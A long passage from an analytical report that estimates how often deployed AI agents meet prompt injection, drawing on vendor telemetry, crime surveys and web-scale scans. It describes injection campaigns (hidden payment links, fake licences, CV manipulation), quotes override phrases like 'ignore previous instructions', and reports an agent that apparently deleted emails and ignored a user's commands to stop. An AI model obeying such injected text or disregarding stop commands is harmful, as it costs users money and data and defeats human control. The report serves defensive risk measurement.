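That omission matters because everyone who plays the game is there to attack, so players' messages can't be used to estimate how many real users would. The attackers' goals may also reflect the game's design. Drawing on Lakera's work, Check Point Research reports that the attackers' most common aim in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model. This finding is evidence about real attackers only if most of the attacks came from customers' applications, rather than from a game that sets players this task. Separate results for the game and the applications would show whether real attackers share that aim.

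Lakera's head of research told eSecurity Planet that indirect attacks succeeded with fewer attempts than direct ones. Players of the game can fail a hundred times without penalty, but a thief who does so on a shop's website risks losing his account, so the average number of attempts per success may differ greatly between the two. Indirect attacks could still be the more effective technique, because hostile text inside a document may well get past a model that would refuse the same request from a user. The analysis is a good source of attack methods for testing an agent. A retailer could estimate an attempt rate from it only if it reported customer traffic separately and counted the harmless messages.

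### How repeated numbers lose their source

GreyNoise's decoy count shows how a figure can lose its context in two retellings. The original describes sessions captured on decoys. Check Point's blog repeats it as about 91,000 attack sessions "probing LLM deployments in a single quarter" and doesn't mention decoys. _Val_, in *Lakera Bulletin*, a newsletter on Check Point's community site, put "91,000+ Attacks Observed" under a headline about hackers exploiting AI deployments. A reader of that newsletter could easily picture 91,000 attacks on working products. Anyone who traces the number back to GreyNoise can correct this in a few minutes, because the original states that the sessions were captured on decoys.

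The claim that prompt injection affects 73% of AI deployments is hard to trace. Some people credit it to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known ranking of security risks in language-model applications, and others to the network company Cisco. It is more likely that one quoted the other, or that somebody named the wrong source, than that both found the same percentage independently. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, which could be mistaken for support for the percentage, but a rank doesn't show how many deployments anyone tested.

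Even if the 73% figure is genuine, it could mean that testers managed an injection in 73% of the systems they examined, or only that attackers had tried one in that share. Check Point's press release offers a more usable measure of weakness, from a review by Lakera that found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. The release gives the reviewer, the sample size and what was examined, but leaves out how serious the weaknesses were and whether anyone had exploited them. The 73% claim should stay out of an estimate unless its citation leads to a document with at least that much detail.

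The other number is a 340% yearly rise in prompt injection, which the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that publishes security guidance, has repeated. The Center's reputation makes the figure more persuasive, but repeating it doesn't confirm it. A 340% rise means 4.4 times as many attacks, which could be an increase from 5 to 22 or from 50,000 to 220,000. The vendor could also have counted more detections because it gained customers, with no change in the rate. Without the starting count and the traffic in both years, a retailer can't use the percentage for any term in the formula, and raising last year's estimate by 340% would be a guess.

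## Attack data from consumers' devices and crime statistics

Business telemetry covers few of the households that would use the browsing agent in Case B. Four other kinds of data cover households, and they count different stages of a fraud. Suppose a woman clicks on an advertisement for a fake shop that sells winter boots. If her antivirus program stops the page from loading, the program's maker counts a blocked attack and she loses nothing. Without the program, she might pay £80 for boots that never arrive. The authorities count that crime only if she reports it. A victim survey, in which a random sample of people describe crimes they have experienced, can include it even if she doesn't. If the criminals later publish her email address and password, a monitoring service may send her an alert.

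A blocked attack is a detected attempt, usually against a person rather than their AI agent. Crime reports and surveys come closer to measuring loss events, although they include some frauds that cost the victim nothing.

### Blocked attacks per user

Gen's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) covers January to June 2026 and draws on the company's consumer products, which include the antivirus programs Norton and Avast and the identity-monitoring service LifeLock. Gen blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in those six months, 109% more than in the previous six. In its press release for the report, Gen (2026) claims "nearly 500 million users", which works out to about 0.23 blocked fake-shop attacks per user in six months.

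The divisor of 500 million users is very rough. It appears to cover all of Gen's brands, including the finance app MoneyLion, and some of those customers may have no web filter. Gen (2026) gave the same rounded number in January, so it can't reflect any growth since. Gen's count of blocked trackers suggests the divisor could be much too high. Gen blocked around 1.9 billion attempts to track people's browsing in the half-year, which is fewer than four per user if all 500 million had the tracking blocker. A single news page can contain more trackers than that, so far fewer people must be running the blocker. If only 100 million users had the fake-shop filter, the rate would be 1.1 blocks per user.

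Even with the right divisor, 0.23 would be the average number of blocks per person, not the share of people who encountered a fake shop. One shopper who keeps clicking on the same advertisement could produce ten blocks while nine others produce none.

Attack counts also vary by season. Gen blocked over 45 million fake-shop attacks in the last quarter of 2025, more than half of that year's total. Multiplying that quarter's count by four would have given about 180 million for the year, at least twice the real number. The 2026 figure has the opposite problem because it leaves out the Christmas shopping season.

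Gen's research on advertising is a better example of how to choose a unit. Gen analysed 14.57 million advertisements that Meta showed in the EU and the UK over 23 days, and classified 4.51 million of them, nearly one in three, as scam-related. These accounted for only 304 million of the 10.76 billion advertisement views in the data, or just under 3%. A browsing agent would encounter advertisements in proportion to how often sites display them, so the 3% figure is more relevant to Case B.

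### Wider coverage and single campaigns

In the first half of 2026, Gen blocked almost 1 million scams in which fraudsters posed as a government body, such as the tax authorities. This was 4.87 times as many as in the previous half-year. But the number of users protected against these scams more than doubled, so blocks per user rose to less than 2.5 times their previous level.

A single campaign accounted for most of the blocks. Without it, the total would have risen less than 2.4-fold and the rate per user less than 1.2-fold. This comparison is slightly unfair because it removes the biggest campaign from only one of the two periods, but it shows how much of the rise one group of fraudsters could have caused.

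American crime reports show a smaller increase, though for an earlier period. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, people reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, up 17% from $789 million in 2024. The number of reports rose 40%, according to an agency notice that Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reproduces. Gen's figure may be right about its own filters, but it doesn't show that these fraudsters now steal five times as much.

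Other increases in Gen's report have similar explanations. Blocked tech support scams, in which a fake error message persuades the victim to call a fraudster, rose 61.6% to 20.3 million. Gen attributes the rise partly to a new filter for such pages and partly to real campaigns, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Scams that impersonate a family member rose more than fivefold, and one text-message campaign made up 39% of them.

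If a million blocked attacks come mostly from one campaign, they aren't independent of each other, just as losses from a shared flaw aren't. A forecast based on them therefore needs a wide range.

In January, Gen's products also detected a spike in code disguised with a technique that Gen had previously seen in campaigns related to Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to the North Korean state. When analysts looked at what the files did and whom they reached, they found that the targets were ordinary consumers, the file names promised bitcoin wallets and leaked OnlyFans material, and the attacks installed coin miners, programs that use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. Gen could easily have misread the spike as espionage, which would have put the wrong attacker and the wrong kind of loss into an estimate.

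### Alerts about leaked data

In the half-year, Norton and LifeLock customers received 3.3 million alerts about leaks whose source Gen had identified, up 628%. More than 1 million of these came in February and reached about one in 26 of that month's active users. This rate is much better than any based on 500 million, because Gen divided by the people who were using the service at the time. The February alert count and the rate imply at most about 27 million active users, or fewer if some people received several alerts.

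The number of alerts doesn't follow the number of breaches. February had the most alerts of the six months but the fewest newly identified breaches, 2,321, while June had the fewest alerts and the most breaches, 5,036. Gen thinks a theft of customer data from the clothing company Under Armour probably contributed to February's peak. The theft is believed to have happened late in 2025, but the alerts came after it was reported in January, so a monthly count of alerts is a poor guide to when criminals were active.

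Some of Gen's alerts are about the use of personal data. Alerts about bank account activity rose 734%, to almost 1.5 million, but Gen had only recently introduced them and was still extending its coverage. It also sent 460,000 alerts in June about credit inquiries, which occur when a lender checks someone's credit record. A genuine car loan application can cause an inquiry, and Gen acknowledges that an inquiry doesn't prove fraud.

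None of these alerts is an attempted attack on an AI agent, but they matter indirectly to the retailer in Case A. The leaked Under Armour data included names, birth dates and postcodes. If the retailer's support assistant identifies customers by those details, a leak makes it easier to impersonate them.

### The first data from consumers' AI agents

Gen also has a product, Sage, that watches AI agents. *Introducing Sage* (2026) describes the first version, released on 19 February 2026 with over 200 detection rules. Sage runs on the user's computer. When an agent is about to run a command, fetch a web address, write a file or install a software package, Sage checks the action and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to decide. Norton's *FAQ* describes a consumer version, which was still in beta on Windows in April.

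Gen's press release lists the most common types of risky behaviour that Sage detected:

1. Running dangerous system commands
2. Opening a channel through which an outsider could control the computer
3. Downloading code from the internet and running it
4. Reading files that contain passwords or keys without authorisation
5. Setting up lasting remote access
6. Attempts to override the agent's instructions

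Gen divides the detections into risky actions that the agent itself takes while working on a task, and outside manipulation. The first group includes the first five items on the list. The second includes the sixth, along with instructions hidden in a page's links or in comments that a browser doesn't display. Only the second group clearly consists of prompt injection attempts. An agent can also do a lot of damage without an attacker. Gen cites a TechCrunch story about a security researcher at Meta who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete. The agent reportedly began deleting emails and ignored her commands to stop. TechCrunch couldn't verify the incident, but if it happened as described, the loss doesn't belong in an estimate of attacks.

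In practice, the two groups overlap. An agent might open a remote channel because a hostile web page told it to, and a rule that matches the command doesn't identify why the agent issued it. Some detections may also be harmless. The installation instructions for many legitimate programs say to download and run a script, and an agent that follows them could trigger the same rule as an attack. The first group is therefore likely to contain attacks, mistakes and normal work in unknown proportions.

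Gen calls the data "an initial signal" because Sage came out during the period and its user base was still growing. The report ranks the rules without stating how many agents or actions Sage checked, so readers can't calculate a rate. At its release, Sage supported Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. The first two are programming tools, which run system commands far more often than an agent that books hotels, and this may partly explain why dangerous commands top the list.

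Sage could eventually supply the attempt rate needed for Case B. If Gen reported that agents had fetched 10 million pages and that an analyst had confirmed hidden instructions in 20 of those pages, the rate would be two per million pages. At 1 billion page reads a year, the agents in Case B would encounter about 2,000 such pages annually.

Gen has already published a figure with a denominator for malicious add-ons. It found around 400 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public directory of add-ons for agents, which was 12% of all the skills available at the time. But exposure to add-ons should be measured by installations rather than listings. If each malicious skill had 10 installations and each of the roughly 2,900 others had 1,000, only about 0.1% of installations would be malicious. If every skill had the same number of installations, the share would be 12%.

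### Crimes reported to the authorities

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint. This average would be a very poor value for L in Case B because it combines very different crimes. Investment scams made up 7% of the complaints but 41% of the losses, at about $118,500 each, while phishing complaints averaged about $1,100. An unwanted purchase by a browsing agent has little in common with a scam in which a fraudster spends months persuading someone to hand over their savings.

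The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, and investment scams made up about 71% of the losses. The FBI's examples are of criminals deceiving people with cloned voices, fake profiles and machine-written messages, not of attacks on people's AI agents. A victim whose agent obeyed hidden text on a web page may never find out, and would probably report an unexplained payment without mentioning AI. Dividing 22,364 by the number of people who use AI agents therefore wouldn't measure how often those agents are attacked.

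The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives a 2025 total of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses. The FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some frauds twice.

Reported losses understate total losses because most victims don't complain. The testimony cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing reported losses by 0.048 would give a total about 21 times as large, but this assumes that people who lost $200,000 are no more likely to complain than people who lost $20. The FTC's highest estimate of total losses for 2024 is $195.9 billion, about 15 times the reported losses. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC (2025) estimates losses of between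 $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, against $2.4 billion reported. The agency says this eightfold range is so wide because little is known about underreporting, particularly of large losses.

Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a single estimate of $148.2 billion for 2025, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The advocacy group's figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have used the same multiplier throughout. Its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud therefore adds no evidence about AI beyond the FBI's.

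### What victim surveys add

A victim survey avoids most of the reporting problem by asking people directly. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, runs a large one in England and Wales, in which interviewers ask people aged 16 and over about the previous 12 months. From interviews in the year to June 2026, it estimated 4.5 million frauds, 11% more than a year earlier, and 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. Unlike Gen's figures, these estimates cover a known population, about 49 million people, so they work out to roughly nine frauds and just under two computer misuse incidents per 100 people a year.

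Victims reported 348,944 frauds directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, in the same year, or about one for every 13 in the survey. For an earlier year, *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million* cites an ONS finding that victims had reported one fraud in eight to the police or to the service's predecessor. The American study's 4.8% is about one in 21. The three fractions cover different crimes and different places to complain, and the choice of fraction could change a total scaled up from a count of reports by a factor of more than 2.5.

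Only 48% of the people selected for the survey took part in the year to March 2026, according to the ONS, although its review found that low participation had little effect on the reliability of the crime estimates. The survey also misses crimes against businesses and thefts that victims haven't noticed.

It is also the best of these sources for the size of ordinary losses. The ONS estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, of which about 3 million involved a loss. The victim lost less than £250 in 70% of those cases, between £250 and £999 in 19%, and £1,000 or more in 11%, including 1% who lost at least £10,000.

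These bands are enough for a rough average. Suppose the typical loss was £100 in the lowest band, £500 in the next, £3,000 between £1,000 and £9,999, and £15,000 above that. The average would be £70 + £95 + £300 + £150 = £615. Since L also includes successes that cost nothing, the average across all 4.2 million frauds would be lower, at about £440. But if the top 1% lost an average of £50,000, the £615 would become £965. L therefore depends heavily on a few very large losses, and the published bands don't show how large those were.

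Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases with a loss. The share was 85% for bank and credit account fraud but 48% for consumer and retail fraud, which includes goods that never arrive. In Case B, such a refund moves the loss from the user to the bank.

### Using the figures for Cases A and B

| Source | Case A: the retailer's assistant | Case B: the browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gen's blocked attacks | Neither a nor L, because the filters run on consumers' devices | A rough a for fake shops and infected checkout pages, but not for prompt injection; no L |
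| Gen's alerts about leaks | A reason to expect more impostors, but no value for a | A reason to expect more attempts on users' accounts, but no value for a |
| Sage | Neither a nor L | Kinds of attack to test for; a only once Gen publishes how many pages and actions it checked |
| FBI and FTC | Neither a nor L for false refunds | Examples of very large losses for L; no a |
| ONS survey | Neither a nor L, because it excludes businesses | L for everyday fraud, and the number of frauds to expect without an agent |

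These data are of very little use to the retailer. Its refund limit and order values are a better guide to L than national averages, which mostly measure consumers' losses. Gen's report does include one relevant finding, from MoneyLion, that fraudsters recruited real people on social media who opened accounts in their own names, passed the identity checks and then handed over their passwords. Gen doesn't say how common this is. If the same people turned to refund fraud, stricter identity checks would not stop them.

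Gen's data are more useful for attacks in Case B that don't need to persuade the agent. In web skimming, criminals add hidden code to a shop's checkout page to copy the card number as it is entered, which works just as well when an agent fills in the form. Gen blocked 996,300 such attacks in six months, or about 0.004 per user a year, dividing by 500 million users. For Case B's 500,000 users, that would be about 2,000 attempts a year, or about 10,000 if only 100 million of Gen's users had the protection. Both estimates assume that the agent visits checkout pages about as often as Gen's users do.

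A fake shop does have to deceive the buyer, and Gen's users are people, so its data doesn't show how often an agent would buy from one. At 0.23 blocks per user in six months, the agents in Case B would meet about 230,000 fake shops a year if they browsed as Gen's users do. Purchases from these shops need a separate line in the estimate, because the user asked for the boots, whereas the loss event chosen earlier was a payment nobody requested.

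At the survey's rate of nine frauds per 100 people, 500,000 users would experience about 45,000 frauds a year even if they never used an agent. If attacks on the agent caused another 500, the total would rise by about 1%. The survey could not detect a change that small, since even the latest year's rise of about 4% in its estimate of overall crime, from 9.3 million to 9.7 million incidents, was not statistically significant. National fraud figures could therefore stay flat while attacks on agents became a serious problem for the people who use them.

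## How often agents meet hostile instructions on the web

The most direct way to find the attempt rate for Case B is to search a large sample of web pages for text written to instruct AI models. Several teams published such searches in 2026. Of those covering the open web, one reports both how many pages were searched and how many contained such text.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

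Their software looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They took the first phrases from earlier research and reported attacks, and generated the rest by swapping words, for example "commands" for "instructions". The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials, source code or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, examined samples in context and checked the unresolved ones individually. They kept a match only if it was an instruction to an AI system rather than a quotation or explanation of one. That left 12,075 injections, 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

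The reviewers made one exception, accepting every match in an HTTP header (the technical information a server sends before the page itself), because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be there. Headers contained 5,408 of the 12,075 injections.

Affected hosts had an average of 34 affected pages each. Site operators placed 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material supplied by others, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and only 220 injections, under 2%, came from user comments and similar contributions. Just 54 templates covered 95% of cases, and the most common one is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

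The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and confirmed 3,312 more injections. These can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team retrieved only pages that matched a search phrase.

### Few of the instructions are aimed at the user

The three sources together contained 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

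| Purpose | Typical instruction | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent | Output random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Disruption by command (part of the row above) | Delete files or a database | 157 | 141 |
| Protect content | Don't reuse this person's data or this text | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Detect bots | If you are an AI, include a certain word | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | Ignore your instructions and do something else | 2,632 | 1,460 |
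| Promote something | Praise this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | Reveal your system prompt or your secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of this text comes from people who don't want AI systems to copy their pages. It can spoil a summary or waste an agent's time, but these people aren't trying to steal from anyone. Even the data-theft row is milder than its name suggests, because nine of its 13 injections target the system prompt, which belongs to the agent's maker, and only four target secrets.

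Customer-support agents are the main targets of both the data-theft and the command prompts. The researchers think this is because these agents are often close to a company's internal systems and may have access to customer data. They inferred the intended targets from the prompts' wording, so the finding doesn't show that any support agent ever read the pages. The assistant in Case A doesn't browse the web, so it would not encounter these pages unless the retailer let it open links that customers send. The finding gives the retailer a reason to test for both kinds of attack, but it doesn't provide an attempt rate.

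### What security companies have found

In April 2026 Google reported on its search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first searched the pages for well-known phrases, then Google's Gemini model classified each suspicious passage as fitting the surrounding document or out of place, and finally people reviewed the results.

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One page was written to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts at data theft and several sites with commands to delete the user's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The people who wrote them had not adopted the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

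People quote this report's finding that the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish a base count or say whether it compared counts or rates. Since the archive's editions vary in size by as much as half, a larger February edition could produce a 32% rise in the count without any change in the rate.

Other companies have published individual cases, which better show what a real attack looks like. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described a case it had found the previous December. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The seller had tried 24 versions of the instructions on the same page, using tiny type, white text on a white background, encoded text and several languages. Unit 42 called this the first reported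 real-world attack of its kind, but said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

Some of Unit 42's other cases are closer to Case B. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link, another to buy running shoes, and a third to make a donation. Unit 42 classified 6.2% of what it detected as attempts at unauthorised transactions and 14.2% as attempts to destroy data, but again did not give the number of detections. The data-destruction share is about 14 times the 1% share of command prompts in the academic study. The categories don't match exactly, and a security company's telemetry probably also contains more malicious sites than a general archive does.

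*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. They include an attempt to steal an API key (a password that programs use), a command to delete a backup folder and a donation scam. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several look like jokes. One page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another contains an instruction to insert the word "cows" into summaries. The case he considers most technically sophisticated has the label "AI funnies" in its code. The page that tries to steal an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle.

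Google and Forcepoint published their reports in the same week, and neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Adding up the cases that companies publish would count some sites twice. The $5,000 PayPal page is on both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and the running-shoe site appears again in a report by a fourth company, Zscaler.

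### Pages per million and Case B

The academic study found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion URLs, or about 8 pages per million. If the agents in Case B drew their 1 billion page reads at random from the same archive, they would encounter about 8,000 pages with injections of any kind each year, or one for every 62 users.

Across all 500,000 users, the same division gives about 8 reads a year of the 10 data-theft pages and about 118 of the 141 pages with command prompts. Both figures are slightly high because the page counts include Censys and Shodan, while the 1.2 billion does not. The data-theft figure is also based on only 10 pages, a count compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, so chance alone would allow between 4 and 15 reads a year.

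Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, give a different rate for the same study, roughly 13 per million pages. They divided all 15,387 injections by the 1.2 billion URLs. That injection total includes the finds from Censys and Shodan and counts a page with three injections three times. For Case B, where an attempt is one reading of a hostile page, 8 per million is the right starting point.

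None of these numbers directly measures the loss event chosen for Case B, a payment the user didn't ask for, because Khodayari and colleagues have no category for payments. Applying Unit 42's 6.2% share for payments to the 8,000 pages would give about 500 attempts a year. As a check, applying Unit 42's 14.2% share for data destruction to the same pages would give about 1,100 destructive pages, nearly ten times the 118 that follow from the academic count. If the payment share is too high by the same factor, the answer is closer to 50. Both 50 and 500 are guesses, but they are better than 8,000, most of which is text unrelated to money.

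These figures also count only encounters with hostile instructions. Most models in the same paper's trials ignored the instructions, so there would be even fewer successful attacks.

### What the agent opens, and what it receives

The calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to open any page in the archive. But people and their agents spend much of their time on popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply past rank 100,000. If 90% of the pages that agents opened were on sites with one affected page per million, and the other 10% were on sites with eight per million, the yearly total would be 900 + 800 = 1,700 instead of 8,000.

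Injection rates also varied by type of site. Shopping sites and job boards had higher rates even in some of the more popular groups, while banking and air travel sites had lower ones. A browsing agent that mostly compares prices would therefore encounter more injections than one that mostly books flights.

An archive also counts each page once, however many people visit it. If somebody hid instructions in a review of a best-selling kettle, and the agents in Case B opened that page 50,000 times a year, that review would cause six times as many encounters as the whole calculation predicts. Conversely, a few sites can account for many of the affected pages. One template in the study, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. If those two site owners deleted it, the number of affected pages would fall by about an eighth.

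The number of encounters also depends on what the agent receives when it opens a page. Many agents never see HTTP headers, which held 45% of the Common Crawl injections. If the number of affected pages fell in proportion, 8,000 encounters would become about 4,500. An agent that works only from screenshots would meet far fewer, since most of the remaining text is invisible. When the researchers loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026, they could confirm only 236 of the 15,387 injections as visible to a person, on 222 pages. That would mean under 200 encounters a year for Case B. However, they didn't look for instructions inside images, which a screenshot-based agent could read.

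### Attackers choose their targets

The corrections so far mostly reduce the estimate. Deliberate targeting increases it, because an attacker who wants an agent's money will try to bring the agent to the page.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that manipulated search results to expose agents to hostile instructions. In the first, the attacker set up a fake documentation page for programming software and filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it. Hidden text on the page told agents that they could clear an error by buying a $3 licence, and gave a payment link. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites, including one about restaurant bookings and one about visas. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and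 told models to rank the fake site first.

Zscaler reports no confirmed victims. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The page also offered the fake licence to human visitors.

A random sample of the web can badly understate this kind of risk. Even if ten fake sites are a tiny share of 1.2 billion pages, search manipulation could bring agents to them more often than that share suggests. If it brought the agents in Case B to such a site in one of every 100,000 page reads, they would make 10,000 visits a year to pages built to take money. No published scan measures how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to run typical shopping and booking searches and check the pages that agents open.

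GitHub provides the clearest evidence of targeting. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub posts in which people report faults, propose changes or comment on them, mostly from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to AI agents. They narrowed down the candidates, checked all those left by hand, and found 2,281 pieces of text addressed to AI, or 16 per million posts. Two thirds were notes that software projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million posts.

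Of those 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to six large AI and cloud companies, and nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied how the project used it. A rate of one in 3.3 million is probably too high for an obscure project and much too low for a well-known one that announces its use of AI agents. The same applies to Case B if its agent becomes widely known, because attackers can then write instructions that fit its tools and its way of asking for approval.

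### Wording that the filters miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Their filter matches known English phrases, so it misses instructions that are disguised, worded differently or written in other languages. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

Hostile instructions can be worded like ordinary requests. In February, Microsoft (2026) described how some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request, which includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Search Engine Journal, the team found them by reviewing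 links in 60 days of email traffic. A search of page text for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" could easily miss these prompts, because they needn't contain such phrases and they sit in links that the user clicks.

Job applications show how much a phrase filter can miss. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real CVs held by the recruitment software company hireEZ. They compared the text visible on the page with the text a computer would extract from the file, and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. Over 90% of these contained no instruction, because the applicants had hidden extra skills or experience instead, often in white type. The team also tested three existing detectors on a sample of the CVs. Two caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated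 ones. The third caught 87%, but fewer than one in 100 of the CVs it flagged had been manipulated.

If the web filter also caught only 7% of injections, the true rate would be about 115 pages per million instead of 8. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many injections the web filter missed, and hidden skills are peculiar to CVs.

### Email, CVs and social networks

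Manipulation can be far more common in a private channel than on the web. In the CV study, 1% of CVs were manipulated, over 1,000 times the rate for web pages. Much of the gap comes from the CV study's broader definition of manipulation, since the web study counted only instructions. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 140 of the CVs contained explicit instructions, or roughly 700 per million, which is still nearly 90 times the web rate. The higher rate makes sense because every applicant has a motive to influence the reader and can be fairly sure that software will process the file.

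In one of the two collections of CVs, the manipulated share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over 17 months, but the estimated number of manipulated CVs rose because far more people applied. Similarly, if the rate per page in Case B halved while the agents read three times as many pages, they would meet 50% more hostile pages.

As with CVs, the sender of an email picks the recipient, but scans of the public web can't cover private mailboxes. If the agent in Case B gained access to its users' email, the company would need a separate attempt rate for messages from unknown senders and could not safely use 8 per million or 700 per million instead.

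Most social media is missing as well, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google has left social media for a separate study. The closest available figures come from Moltbook, a social network on which the users are AI agents and which Meta bought in March 2026, and they vary enormously:

- An assessment cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* flagged 506 prompt injections in the network's first 72 hours.
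- *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a public collection of the network's content, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections.
- Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a student paper, gives a rate of 18.85% for a first collection of 47,735 items and 10.07% for a larger one of 137,014.

Keane attributes the drop to the timing of the first collection and points to a single account. But the paper counts 4,209 injections in the first collection, which is 8.8% of 47,735, so the higher rate must have a different denominator. Another analysis, *The Substring Trap*, shows how much such rates can depend on the detection code. Its keyword scanner reported injections in 9.87% of 207,391 posts by AI agents, and correcting three lines of the matching code reduced this to 1.48%.

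Even 1.48% is about 1,800 times the rate on the open web. If one in 1,000 page reads in Case B were a post on a network like this, those million reads would produce nearly 15,000 encounters, almost twice as many as the other 999 million reads. Few people send a shopping agent to Moltbook, but the company should still estimate a separate rate for any unusual source that its agents read often.

### The age of the figures

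The October 2025 archive is over a year old. Google found a 32% rise in malicious pages over three months, but two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, particularly without a base count. If that pace had continued, malicious pages would be about 3.7 times as common by December 2026, and the 8 data-theft encounters in Case B would become 29. On GitHub, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new posts. However, this was mainly because more projects were leaving notes for their own agents.

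Old injections also tend to stay online. Of the affected pages for which Khodayari and colleagues found an earlier copy, 93% already had an injection three months before, and 66% a year before. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable in November 2026, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. An agent released next year could therefore encounter instructions written in 2025 for a much weaker model, as well as newer attacks.

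## Errors in threat counts and what independent checks have found

Most of the counts so far depend on a detector, meaning any filter or rule that separates hostile from harmless input. Detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless text, and these errors rarely cancel out. Harmless inputs usually outnumber attacks by hundreds or thousands to one, so a detector that wrongly flags even a tiny share of them can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

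### Correcting for false alarms and misses

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless inputs that it leaves alone. Anyone who knows both can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. Epidemiologists do this for medical tests, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that all flags are either real catches or false alarms:

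flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a detector flags 1% of prompts and catches 80% of attacks. If its specificity is 99.5%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, the true attack rate is 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63%. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags about 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, and misses about 125 attacks. If its specificity is 99.0%, the true attack rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 1,000 flags. Check Point's figure of nearly 1% therefore can't be used to estimate the true attack rate without the detector's specificity.

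If the filter in Case A flagged 1% of the retailer's 2 million conversations, the number of attempts would depend on its specificity as follows:

| Specificity | True rate | Attempts a year in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.13% | 22,500 |
| 99.5% | 0.63% | 12,600 |
| 99.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 98.0% | −1.3% | Impossible |

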